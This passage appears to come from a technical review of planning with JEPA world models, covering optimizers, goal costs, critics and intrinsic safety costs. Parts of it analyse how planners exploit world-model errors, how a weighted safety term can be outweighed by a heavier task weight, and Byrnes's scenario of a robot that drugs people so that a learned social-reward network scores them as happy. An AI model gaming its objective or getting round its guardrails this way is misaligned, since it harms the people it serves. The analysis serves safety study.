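Changing the cost can also make gradient-based planning work better. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) gives LeWM a redesigned energy and minimizes it with L-BFGS, a gradient method that also estimates curvature. It succeeded in 96.5% of trials on average over four simulated tasks. Other optimizer settings reached between 91.0% and 94.0% on the same energy, so the choice of optimizer mattered fairly little with a well-shaped cost. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues,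 2026) likewise improved on LeWM with several solvers by reshaping its latent space. The difficulty with gradient-based planning seems to come largely from the shape of the cost being minimized.

### Plans that look good only to the model

A smooth surface is not enough if the model is wrong about where it leads. An optimizer looks for low predicted cost, and one way to get it is to find actions for which the model's error happens to be favourable. If $\epsilon$ is the real cost of a plan minus its predicted cost, then

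$$-\nabla C_{\mathrm{pred}} = -\nabla C_{\mathrm{true}} + \nabla \epsilon$$

Each gradient step therefore combines a move that improves the plan with a move that makes the model more overoptimistic about it.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CriticJEPA* with a frozen JEPA model that steers a simulated ant through a maze. They reset the simulator to the same state before carrying out each plan. The real distance to the target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 latent units during the first 10 gradient steps, but was 23.4 after 90 steps. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

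They then gave the model eight candidate plans at each of 300 states and checked how often it picked the one that really worked best, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. The model was right 12.0% of the time when the candidates came from long gradient searches, 27.0% when they were action sequences from the training data, and 22.0% when they came from a network that had learned which actions lead from one state to another. The training-data sequences were easiest to rank but led to the worst choices, because nobody had selected them with the goal in mind. Picking the best of 100 network proposals, without any gradient steps, left a real distance of 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any length they tested.

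So the same model can work fairly well for evaluating plausible plans but poorly for finding new ones. More search doesn't fix this. When Liu and colleagues ran the original gradient planner three times on 50 maze tasks, it solved 72% on average, and 46 of the 50 at least once. With five times as many starting points for its lowest-level search, it averaged 70%.

CEM can have the same problem, since it too may select actions unlike those in the model's training data. In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a planner that only chose among proposed action sequences solved 43 of 112 Metaworld tasks on which CEM had failed, and failed on 10 that CEM had solved. With a second world model, the figures were 60 and 6.

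*Skill-JEPA* (2026) limits the search differently, by having the planner combine learned skills instead of raw actions. This raised LeWM's average success in 15 of 16 combinations of task and sampling planner. The simplest planner, which picks the best of its initial samples without refining them, was among the best on three of the four tasks when the goal was 80 steps away. How a planner generates candidate plans seems to matter at least as much as how it refines them.

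### How long a plan takes

Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a planner built on the video generator Cosmos takes about four minutes. For the 18 actions allowed in their pick-and-place trials, planning would take nearly 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Because Cosmos also tried a tenth as many action sequences, it took roughly 150 times as long on each. This is strong practical support for LeCun's view that a planner shouldn't predict pixels, although 16 seconds is still far too slow for a robot working beside people.

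Smaller representations speed up planning further. Maes and colleagues report that LeWM, which encodes each frame with about 200 times fewer vectors than DINO-WM, plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders.

Driving leaves less time to search for actions. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged that CEM needs too much computation for a car, so their model chooses from a fixed list of trajectories taken from human driving. By compressing the representation, they could score 256 trajectories in 0.8 seconds, about 100 times faster than with DINO-WM. A car at 50 km/h covers 11 metres in that time. The chosen trajectory ended 4.0 metres from a goal that was on average 20 metres away. With a list of 8,192 trajectories, that error fell to 2.8 metres. The goal was the camera image the car recorded a few seconds later. A car would not have that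 image in advance, so the experiment tests the world model more than it tests driving.

### Policies that never search

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, avoids the planning time. It is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions without searching, which LeCun calls acting in Mode-1. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text, and train it further on recordings of people operating robots. Some VLAs, such as $\pi_{0.5}$ from the company Physical Intelligence, start from random numbers and turn them into a short sequence of actions in several passes. These passes aren't a search, because the model neither predicts what the actions would do nor compares alternatives.

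Terver and colleagues, who work on planners, credit VLAs with the best results in robot manipulation. A VLA also takes its goal in words, while most JEPA planners need an image of the goal. But a VLA cannot test an action before carrying it out, and it can fail badly in situations unlike its training data. In the RoboJEPA trials, the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ beat the planner at pick-and-place but failed at almost every simple grasp.

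*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a JEPA in this kind of controller, adding two new networks to a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. A predictor forecasts future representations from the current images and the instruction, and an action network uses the predictor's internal states to produce the next movements. Both networks learn from human demonstrations. The controller scored 97% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 79% on a version with altered conditions.

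The predictor receives the instruction but no candidate action. It forecasts roughly what the scene would look like next in a demonstration, so it can't predict what would happen if the robot did something else, and a planner couldn't use it to compare plans. It still improved performance. When the team first trained the predictor on DROID videos without action labels, success rose from 79% to 92% on the altered tasks and from 45% to 80% on two real tasks that required two arms to work together. Longer training on the original demonstrations reached only 82% on the altered tasks. This supports LeCun's claim that machines can learn much of what they need by watching, even though the resulting robot doesn't plan.

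### Does any of them learn from its own plans?

LeWAM has both a planner and a policy. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, train its encoder, world model and policy together, with the loss

$$L = L_{\mathrm{dyn}} + L_{\mathrm{act}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next latent state, and the second trains the policy to reproduce recorded actions. During planning, the policy proposes a few actions, the world model predicts the resulting state, and the policy proposes more actions from that state until the sequence is complete. The planner generates many such sequences, improves each by gradient descent with a small penalty for departing from the policy's proposal, and picks the one with the lowest cost. *CEM-GD*, by Huang, Lale and colleagues, combined sampling with gradient refinement in 2021, but took its starting sequences from CEM.

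LeWAM succeeded in an average of 93.5% of trials across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWM with CEM. It also made 52.5 plans per second, while LeWM made 1.62. This is the best evidence so far that a JEPA planner can search with gradients, provided that the search starts near a good answer. However, most of LeWAM's success comes from its policy, which averaged 86.7% on four tasks without any planning. Planning added 14.7 percentage points on Push-T. When goals were 100 steps away, LeWAM's success rate fell to 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWM.

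On a physical robot, Fu and colleagues used only the policy. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 26 for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method. These differences are too small to rank the three.

LeCun proposed that the planner find an action $a^*$ and the policy learn to reproduce it. The policies in LeWAM and V-JEPA Policy instead learn to reproduce actions from recordings, and in LeWAM the policy influences the planner rather than the reverse. Nguyen, Xu and Huang, in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), also train a fast policy on a frozen world model, but their policy replaces the search without learning from it. It uses a network that infers which action leads from the current state towards the goal. On three tasks it beat every CEM setting they tried. On Push-T it reached 84.2%, while the best CEM setting reached 90% with 35 times as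 much computation for planning. *LePlanner* (2026) has a similar aim, and Liu and colleagues describe it as amortizing planning with a recurrent controller.

MuZero trained its policy on the results of its own tree search, so this part of the proposal has worked in games since 2019. Slow planning may once have been an obstacle to doing the same in JEPA systems. Planning 100,000 actions would take 18 days at 16 seconds per action, but about half an hour at LeWAM's speed.

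Overoptimistic plans are a better reason for caution, because a policy that copied the output of a long gradient search would also copy its mistakes. An agent could avoid copying some of them by training only on plans that turned out well when it carried them out. Its short-term memory is supposed to record how they turned out. Recorded demonstrations are an easier source of good actions where they exist, but a policy trained on the agent's own plans could acquire skills that nobody has demonstrated.

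## Goals, distances and critics: the cost a latent planner minimizes

Whether a planner searches by CEM or by gradient, it needs a number to minimize, and in most JEPA planners that number is the distance to a picture of the finished task. If $z_g$ is the representation of the picture, the planner looks for the actions that minimize

$$E(a_1, \ldots, a_T) = \| \hat{z}_T - z_g \|_1$$

where $\hat{z}_T$ is the representation that the world model predicts after the last action. V-JEPA 2-AC uses this L1 distance, while LeWM uses the squared distance.

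This cost works well when the task only requires moving steadily closer to a goal. In three reaching tests by Assran and colleagues, a real arm's gripper moved closer to its goal with every step and ended less than 4 cm away.

### A wall between the agent and the goal

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It stands just to the left of a wall one square thick, and its goal is just to the right of the wall, so the straight-line distance is 2 squares. The only gap in the wall is four squares up. The shortest route is four moves up, two across and four down, for a total of 10 moves.

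| Moves made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves left on the shortest route | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight-line distance to the goal | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The world model in this example makes no mistakes, but if the cost is the straight-line distance to the goal, the first correct move raises it from 2.0 to 2.2. A planner that imagines five moves and scores the last state would stand still, because the cost of doing so is 2.0 and the cost of the correct route is 4.1. Replanning doesn't help, because the comparison gives the same result every time. The planner chooses the correct route only if it looks at least nine moves ahead.

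Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found the same problem in sixteen Metaworld tasks, where an arm may have to move around an object before grasping it. They replaced the learned world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from their targets. Looking five steps ahead, the planner succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. A learned model built on V-JEPA 2.1 reached 40% at twenty steps, so a better predictor would have made almost no difference at that distance.

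Looking further ahead helps but takes more computation. For distant goals, replanning with five-step predictions succeeded in 30% of trials. Extending the predictions to the goal raised this to 47%, and giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. Latent distance is a useful guide at short range. When the world model chose among eight actions that a VLA proposed, success rose from 65% to 77%.

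The example assumes that distance in latent space at least follows straight-line distance. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested this on a reproduction of LeWM in the two-room maze. Latent distance rose with true distance up to about 80 units, then levelled off, and fell slightly beyond about 120 units. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore lower the cost. Two points on opposite sides of the wall were on average 4% closer in latent space than two points equally far apart in the same room. When goals were 100 steps away, the planner reached 26% of them, and in 26 of its 37 failures it ended farther from the goal than it started.

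The encoder had kept the necessary information. A linear function could recover the agent's position from the latent state almost perfectly, and the predictor stayed fairly accurate for 75 steps, three times the planning horizon. Singh found the same flattening in the weights that Maes and colleagues had released. Singh lists both one-step prediction accuracy and success on distant goals for three versions of the model. Of these, the version with the least accurate predictions reached the largest share of distant goals, 80%. Training a model to predict well evidently doesn't ensure that distances in its latent space are useful for planning.

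### What a picture cannot specify

A goal image also specifies many details that don't matter. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses a frozen I-JEPA encoder, which was trained on still images and represents each image as 256 patches. The usual cost averages the differences over all the patches. If a mug covers four of them, its position directly affects less than 2% of the terms, while a change in lighting since the goal image was taken could affect every term. Wang and colleagues similarly complain that pretrained encoders in general keep many visual details irrelevant to planning.

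The goal image must also exist before the robot has done the task, which is seldom practical outside a laboratory. Feng and colleagues add that such an image may give a planner information it wouldn't have in real use, so test results with goal images may be too favourable.

Some goals can't be shown in a picture of the final state. An instruction such as "never touch the stove" or "use as little power as possible" concerns the whole path. *Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cost that depends only on the predicted endpoint gives the same score to any two paths that end in the same place. Carrying a knife around someone's hand gets the same score as carrying it straight over the hand. LeCun's total cost can express goals about the whole path because it adds up a cost for every predicted state.

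Adding up the distance to the goal over all the steps is not the same thing. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) averages the distance over the predicted path and reports that this worked far better than scoring only the end, but its main tests had no walls. In the example above, the average distance is 2.7 over the ten correct moves and 2.0 for standing still, so a planner that minimized the average would stay where it was even if it could foresee reaching the goal.

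*Traj-LeWM* instead learns a cost for whole paths. A small network gives each step a score based on the current latent state, the change to the next one, the direction of the goal and how far along the path the step comes. The scores are then averaged, and the planner adds the result to the usual endpoint distance. Training teaches the network to prefer an expert's path over three alternatives:

- the same path paired with the wrong goal;
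- the same path with noise added between its two ends;
- a path on which the planner failed.

Huang and colleagues report that the success rate rose by 14 percentage points on moving a cube, by 7 on each of the two-joint arm and two-room maze tasks, and by 3 on Push-T. On a real Franka arm, it rose from 50% to 70% over the same 20 tasks. This kind of cost could in principle learn to penalize carrying a knife over a hand, but only if the training examples included that mistake.

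### Learning how far away the goal is

In the wall example, the ideal cost would be the number of moves left. Singh trained a small network to estimate this number. Given two frames from the same recording, it learned to predict how many steps apart they were, with no information about positions or walls. The planner used this estimate as its cost, with the encoder and predictor unchanged. For comparison, Singh also tried a cost that used a linear function to estimate positions from the latent states and measured the straight-line distance between them.

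| Cost | Extra cost for crossing the wall | Goals reached, Singh's reproduction | Goals reached, released LeWM weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | −4% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0% | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | +24% | 98% | 34% |

All the goals were 100 steps away. On the reproduction, the learned cost did best because it had learned the effect of the wall, even though it estimated spatial distance less accurately than the decoded positions did. It did much worse on the released weights, whose predictor is less accurate. The cost network had been trained on encoded images but was applied to predicted states during planning, and with the released weights its error was 74% higher on predicted states than on real ones. Training it on predicted states as well reduced the gap to 11%, and the 34% in the table already includes this correction.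 These results come from one simple maze, with 50 goals per test.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos start from the observation that the ordinary distance usually works close to the goal. They add a small network, the adapter, that transforms the predicted and goal representations before the planner compares them. At first the adapter changes nothing. Its training works outwards from the goal:

1. The planner starts from positions near a goal and records what it sees on the way.
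2. On each successful run, the adapter learns to give later observations a lower cost than earlier ones. For an earlier observation $e$, a later one $l$ and a goal $g$, the loss is $\max\{0,\; m + c(l, g) - c(e, g)\}$, where $c$ is the adapted cost and $m$ is a margin.
3. Failed runs also help. The adapter learns to give a lower cost to those of their observations that lie closer to successful routes.
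4. The planner starts again from a wider area, using the improved cost.

In DotWall, which has two rooms and a doorway, training covered eight such areas and 6,121 runs. On 50 test cases with new goals, success rose from 54% to 98%. Most of the improvement came from goals in the other room, where the planner's successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25 trials. In PointMaze, a U-shaped corridor, success rose from 82% to 96%.

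The adapter also improved the cost in rooms where the wall and the doorway had moved. Near a doorway, 39% of the steps that shortened the route raised the cost without the adapter, as in the example above, and only 16% did with it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos didn't test planning in these new rooms. Their method needs a signal for when a run has succeeded, which is a simple form of reward, and it needs starting positions all around the goal. Covering those positions is easy for a ball with two coordinates but could take a great deal of work for a robot arm among many objects.

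Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, a team that includes LeCun, build the number of remaining steps into the representation itself. They assume a cost of 1 for every step on which the agent is not at its goal. The value $V(s, g)$ is minus the total future cost, and they train the encoder $h$ so that

$$V(s, g) = -\| h(s) - h(g) \|$$

For any recorded step before the goal, training compares the value of the state with the cost of one step plus the value of the next state:

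$$x = -1 + \gamma V(s_{t+1}, g) - V(s_t, g), \qquad L = |\tau - \mathbf{1}_{x<0}|\, x^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\tau$ is close to 1, so the loss is large when a recorded step was better than the estimate and small when it was worse. The estimates therefore follow the best moves in the data, so the encoder can learn short routes even from recordings of random movement.

The best version replaces the ordinary distance with a quasi-distance, which can be longer in one direction than in the other. For example, knocking a cup off a table takes fewer steps than putting it back. This version raised success over the best JEPA trained only on prediction from 55% to 71% in a two-room world with short moves, from 89% to 96% with longer moves, and from 54% to 63% in mazes. With the ordinary distance, success in the mazes was only 49%.

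These values become unreliable far from the goal, partly because of the discount. At a distance of $d$ steps, one extra step changes the value by $\gamma^d$. If $\gamma$ is 0.98, the change is 0.82 at 10 steps but only 0.02 at 200, where small errors in the network could easily hide it. Destrade and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy of representations might handle long distances better.

Their results also raise a problem for the 2022 design. The encoder gave the best distances when they trained it on values alone and trained the predictor afterwards. When they trained both together, success fell to 61%, 85% and 43%. LeCun had hoped that making representations predictable would also make them useful for planning, but in these small worlds the two aims conflicted. Temporal straightening is more encouraging, because training for prediction and penalizing bends worked together. In one maze,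 Wang and colleagues found that the latent distance after straightening closely matched the number of steps to the goal.

None of this work has yet solved the problem for tasks with much physical contact. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) also learns a cost from the order of steps in demonstrations, but for these tasks it plans with plain latent distance instead.

### Goals in words

Stating a robot's goal in language would remove the need for a goal image, and Assran and colleagues describe this as more natural. The simplest method is to turn a sentence into the representation a goal image would have had. Strohm and colleagues trained a small network to do this on a frozen world model, in a simulated scene where a disc pushes small coloured objects into zones.

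They first had to repair the world model, because LeWM succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials there. The encoder had learned to leave out the disc and the objects because so little of the image changed when the disc moved. Adding a loss for recovering the action, as in PLDM, raised average success to 35%.

When the goal was a sentence, the disc reached the named zone in 84% of trials, compared with 100% when the goal was an image. Pushing was much harder. On the two middle levels of difficulty, a single sentence such as "push the purple object to the blue zone" succeeded in about 4% of trials. A series of sentences, one for each stage of the push, raised this to 25%, about as good as a single goal image. With an image for each stage, success was 62% and 55% on the two levels. The 25% is still weak, since a disc that always moves in one well-chosen direction succeeds in 20% of trials on the easier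 level, though it never succeeds on the harder one.

Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, have the predictor produce the stages itself. Their model, LAGO, predicts the next state from an action. It can also take an instruction and a fraction such as 0.4, and predict what the scene should look like when the agent is 40% of the way there. The planner uses five such subgoals and looks for a path that passes close to each. Training used 10,000 demonstrations with written instructions but without recorded actions.

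LAGO did best in Kingdom, a grid world where stepping into water ends the attempt. At a medium distance it reached 84% of its goals, compared with 30% for a policy that imitated the same demonstrations. LAGO's cost has no term for water, but the demonstrators had walked around it, so the subgoals led around it too. The imitating policy did better at moving a cube with a simulated arm over the two longest distances, with 45% and 40% against LAGO's 29% and 11%.

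A classifier can also supply the cost, by judging from an image whether the robot has carried out an instruction. Nair and others used one for planning in 2021. Later systems use large models trained on captioned pictures to measure how well an image matches a sentence. Barbeau and colleagues tested two of these models without further training, using a perfect simulator to predict the results of actions. Planning with them succeeded in 6% and 9% of trials in Kingdom, and in 0% and 13% in a scene with a drawer, a window and a cube. Fine-tuning one of them on the demonstrations helped, but LAGO still did better in both worlds. A larger model that estimates progress on a task needs about 0.45 seconds per image, so judging 300 candidate plans one after another would take over two minutes.

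### The critic LeCun specified

In the 2022 design, a goal is only one part of the cost. The energy of a state is $C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$, where $IC$ is the intrinsic cost and $TC$ is the critic. For a remembered state from time $t$ and the intrinsic cost at a later time $t + \delta$, the critic's training minimizes

$$\| IC(s_{t+\delta}) - TC(s_t) \|^2$$

Suppose a robot's intrinsic cost is high when its battery is empty. If it has often run out of power some time after entering the cellar, the critic learns to give the cellar a high cost. The planner can then avoid the cellar without simulating everything that would follow. In LeCun's design, the critic also lets the configurator use a learned cost to direct the agent towards a subgoal.

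The JEPA planners described so far have no intrinsic cost. If $IC(s)$ is zero for every state, a critic that outputs zero everywhere minimizes the loss above, so training it would achieve nothing. MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC avoid this problem because their critics predict a reward from outside the agent. Most JEPA planners use no reward either, so a critic of the kind LeCun describes would have nothing to predict.

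A learned goal distance can nevertheless do much of what a critic does. Destrade and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each time step the agent is not at the goal and train a distance to predict the total, which is a prediction of future cost. Singh's network estimates the same total without a discount. It let a planner that looks 25 steps ahead reach goals 100 steps away, and LeCun's main reason for having a critic is to spare the agent long simulations. These distances also work for any goal image, so they could serve for subgoals. By the functional standard, JEPA systems therefore have a critic, although the evidence from learned distances comes from tasks no harder than simulated mazes.

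In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues at Meta built a module they call a critic. They trained a world model on instructional and first-person videos to describe actions and their results in words. The critic, a separate language model with 1 billion parameters, scores the plans. It learned to give a lower cost to a plan that continues sensibly and a higher cost to one with irrelevant or out-of-order steps.

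In a test where irrelevant steps followed a complete plan, this critic gave its lowest cost at the point where the plan was complete in 96.9% of cases, compared with 67.3% for the best general-purpose model. On plans from a different collection, which listed actions without describing their results, its accuracy fell to 50.0%, about the same as the best alternative. People who compared plans for tasks such as cooking clearly preferred the ones with a low predicted cost. Chen and colleagues tested the written plans but did not have a robot carry them out.

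The specification standard is harder to meet. LeCun allows a critic to learn from experts by inferring what their behaviour seems to optimize, and the costs in *Traj-LeWM* and the Meta system come close to that. But he describes the critic's principal role as predicting the agent's own intrinsic cost from its own stored experience, and none of these systems does so. Mylonas and Spyropoulos come nearest to the training procedure, since their planner learns from its own stored runs, but those runs record only which observation came later and whether the run succeeded, not how costly each state was. A robot with such a critic might estimate that the sink is 40 steps away, but it could not learn that its battery usually runs out after 30.

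## Intrinsic cost: hard-wired drives and safety limits

A critic can learn that a robot's battery usually runs out after 30 steps only if the robot already counts an empty battery as a cost. In the 2022 design, the intrinsic cost does this. LeCun builds both halves of the cost module out of separate terms, so that the energy of a state $s$ is

$$C(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

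The $IC_i$ are fixed terms and the $TC_j$ are the critic's trained terms. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. For a robot, the fixed terms would measure things like excessive force, dangerous heat and low battery charge. LeCun would add drives that help the robot learn, such as curiosity, and social drives, such as finding human pain unpleasant. He writes that the fixed terms have to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

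LeCun has since promoted this as an advantage. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in the post *AMI not AGI?*, he adds that developers make language models safe by fine-tuning them. A fine-tuned model has only learned a tendency to behave well, whereas an objective-driven agent would choose its actions by minimizing a cost that includes the guardrails. It would also predict the consequences of its actions. LeCun told an audience at Brown University (2026) that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

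### Three plans for a box

Suppose a robot has to slide a box onto a shelf, but someone's arm is in the way. It can push through, carry the box around by a longer route, or wait. Its cost has three terms:

- The force term is fixed. It adds 1 for every 10 newtons of contact force above 20.
- The battery term is fixed. It adds 1 for every 10 percentage points of charge below 30%.
- The task term is trained. It is 1 while the box is off the shelf and 0 once the box is in place.

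LeCun's architecture adds up the cost of every predicted state. To simplify the arithmetic, the table instead scores each plan once, based on its peak force, final battery charge and whether it finishes the task. The weights are listed in the order force, battery, task.

| Plan | Peak force | Final charge | Three terms | Total with weights 1, 1, 3 | Total with weights 1, 1, 5 | Total with weights 0, 1, 3 |
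|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 60 N | 50% | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Go around | 10 N | 20% | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 N | 60% | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

With the first set of weights, the robot takes the longer route, and waits if that route is blocked. If the task weight is raised from 3 to 5, the robot still takes the longer route when it is free, but when it is blocked the robot pushes against the arm, because pushing now has a lower cost than waiting. If the configurator sets the force weight to zero, the robot pushes even when the longer route is free. The force term itself is the same in all three cases.

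A sufficiently important task can therefore override a guardrail that is only one term in a weighted sum. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Forbidding the configurator to lower the force weight would not be enough, because raising the task weight has the same effect.

LeCun saw part of this problem. He warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make an agent's drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He therefore suggests that the configurator should only reweight the fixed terms but have more freedom with the critic. In the example, though, reweighting alone is enough to disable the guardrail. A designer could set a minimum for the force weight and a maximum for the task weight, but the 2022 paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to choose the weights.

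### Limits instead of prices

Researchers in reinforcement learning often keep safety out of the sum and treat it as a constraint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works, give the usual form:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_c$ is its expected total safety cost, and $d$ is a budget. A common way to train such a policy is to maximize $J_r - \lambda (J_c - d)$ and raise $\lambda$ while the cost exceeds the budget. This multiplier weights the safety cost as LeCun's $u_i$ does, except that violations determine its value and no configurator can switch it off. In the example of the robot with the blocked route, with a task weight of 5 and a budget of zero, $\lambda$ would rise past 1.25, above which waiting has a lower total cost than pushing.

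SafeDreamer builds this method into a Dreamer-style agent, which learns from both the rewards and the safety costs of imagined futures. PIGDreamer does something similar for agents that observe only part of the state, and uses extra information during training that the deployed agent will not have. FOSP, meant for robots that learn first from recordings and then from practice, combines the world model's predictions with an analysis of which states the robot can safely reach. Wang and colleagues treat all three as direct evidence that a world model can support safer decisions, provided the costs in the benchmark correspond to real hazards. They also cite CASE, which reports that constrained model-based policies can still break their limits while learning and exploring.

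A limit $d$ on the expected cost is weak because it constrains only the average. If $d$ is 1, a robot may do no harm in 99 runs and cause 100 units of harm in the next. A rule that no more than 2% of runs may cause harm would also allow this. Only a limit on the harm in each run would exclude it, and such a limit may stop the robot from doing much that is useful.

These constrained agents work as a guardrail in their benchmarks, so the safety half of the intrinsic cost exists by the functional standard. It does not meet the specification standard, because LeCun wants a fixed function inside the agent and these agents rely on learned predictions of cost, which can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

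Most of the JEPA planners described in earlier sections minimize only some distance to a goal, with no separate term for drives or safety. LAGO avoids water only because it follows its demonstrators. LeWAM penalizes straying from its policy, but this guards against errors in the model and only incidentally against harm.

A stricter solution leaves the cost unchanged and adds a shield, a separate filter that rejects or replaces unsafe commands before they reach the motors. One type allows a command only if the robot would still have a backup plan that leads to safety. SafeDPA, which uses a related kind of filter, was tested on a radio-controlled car under disturbances it had not encountered before. The 2022 design has no such module, though an engineer could add one. Wang and colleagues recommend that layers of protection use partly independent evidence. A shield that relies on the same faulty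 camera as the planner will often miss the same obstacle.

### What a fixed term can see

The fixed cost terms take the agent's learned state as their input. A gauge can measure the battery's current charge, but a planner has to score future states, which only the world model can supply. V-JEPA 2-AC has no sense of touch, so a force term added to it would have to estimate how hard the gripper was pressing on something from the predicted representation of a camera image.

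Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot that approaches a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state no longer represents the obstacle, the world model may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose it. Delay in carrying out the plan can then leave the robot too little time to stop. A collision term would have worked as written, returning zero because the predicted path contained no obstacle. Training can cause the internal state to omit details that are irrelevant to the reward or hard to predict, even when they matter for safety.

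A safety cost can fail because perception misses an obstacle or because nobody wrote a cost term for the harm. A robot whose only safety term covers collisions may correctly predict that it will spill hot soup and still do it. Better perception would not supply the missing term, just as adding terms would not help the robot detect an obstacle it had missed.

Planning makes underestimated costs more likely to matter because the search tends to select plans that the model predicts will turn out better than they would, as with the simulated ant in the maze. Some of these plans are more dangerous than the model predicts.

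A frozen cost term can become inaccurate if the encoder keeps learning. A number that used to signal a nearby hand may come to represent something else, but the term will still treat it as a sign of a hand. This problem comes up in the discussion below Byrnes (2023), *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. One commenter replies that the world model could learn so slowly that it would in effect change only between versions, giving people time to check the cost against it. Freezing the encoder, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, removes the problem but also prevents the robot from learning to see new hazards.

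The gradients could also distort the agent's perception. LeCun writes that the gradient of the energy can flow back through the perception module, and that it can be used for learning. If training adjusted the encoder only to lower the energy, the encoder could easily do so by representing a hot stove as a cold one. The agent's builders would have to ensure that the intrinsic cost influences its actions without altering its perception.

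### Curiosity

Curiosity is easier to define than most drives. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes an agent that can predict how reliable its own predictions are. When the agent is unsure what an action will do, it should try it, observe the result and correct its model if necessary. His example is eight-month-old infants in highchairs, who throw toys on the ground one after another and watch them fall. A helium balloon fascinates them once they have learned that objects fall.

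One standard way to measure this kind of uncertainty is to train several predictors on the same experience and see how much they disagree. As an intrinsic cost, it could look like this:

$$IC_{\mathrm{cur}}(s, a) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \| \mathrm{Pred}_i(s, a) - \overline{\mathrm{Pred}}(s, a) \|^2$$

where the bar marks the average of the $N$ predictions. Disagreement is a better measure than surprise. An agent that sought out every unpredictable event could spend its life tossing a coin. After enough tosses, predictors trained on squared error all give the same average answer, and the bonus disappears. For a button that the agent has never pressed, they are likely to disagree until it presses it.

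Several model-based agents use uncertainty in this way. WAKER trains without rewards and chooses environments where it estimates that its world model's errors are largest. Wang and colleagues report that this made agents more robust when the environment varied. COPlanner penalizes uncertainty when it plans over several imagined steps and seeks it out when it explores the real environment.

Curiosity and safety conflict because the situations where an agent could learn the most are also the ones where its predictions of danger are least reliable. In LeCun's sum, the two would be weighted terms, so enough curiosity could outweigh caution. ActSafe gives safety priority by looking for informative actions only among policies that look safe on a pessimistic estimate.

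Of the JEPA planners, the one Feng and colleagues tested in simulated kitchens comes closest to having a hard-wired drive. It gives a bonus to plans with uncertain outcomes, using a fixed function of predicted states, as LeCun asked. But the bonus only helps the robot find the fridge, and the world model does not learn from what the robot sees during the search.

### A term for someone else's pain

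Force is easy to write into a cost because it can be measured in newtons, but human pain is hard to include because it has no unit and no sensor can measure it. LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes, who works full-time on how to design such drives, tried to turn them into a procedure. He says the procedure is a guess at what LeCun had in mind.

1. The robot records video and sound while it moves around, perhaps at random.
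2. People rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions. Is the robot interacting with humans? Is it in their company? Is someone praising it? Are people nearby experiencing joy? Is anyone in pain?
3. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, in which pain counts against the total.
4. The designers freeze the network and install it as a fixed term.

Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they thank it deliriously for every dose. The network might well give this scene the best possible score, because the robot is among joyful people who praise it and nobody is in pain.

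In situations unlike its training data, such a robot depends on the frozen network to rate scenes that no one labelled and on the critic to estimate the intrinsic cost of plans the robot has never tried. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as they were when Chen and colleagues' critic scored plans from an unfamiliar collection.

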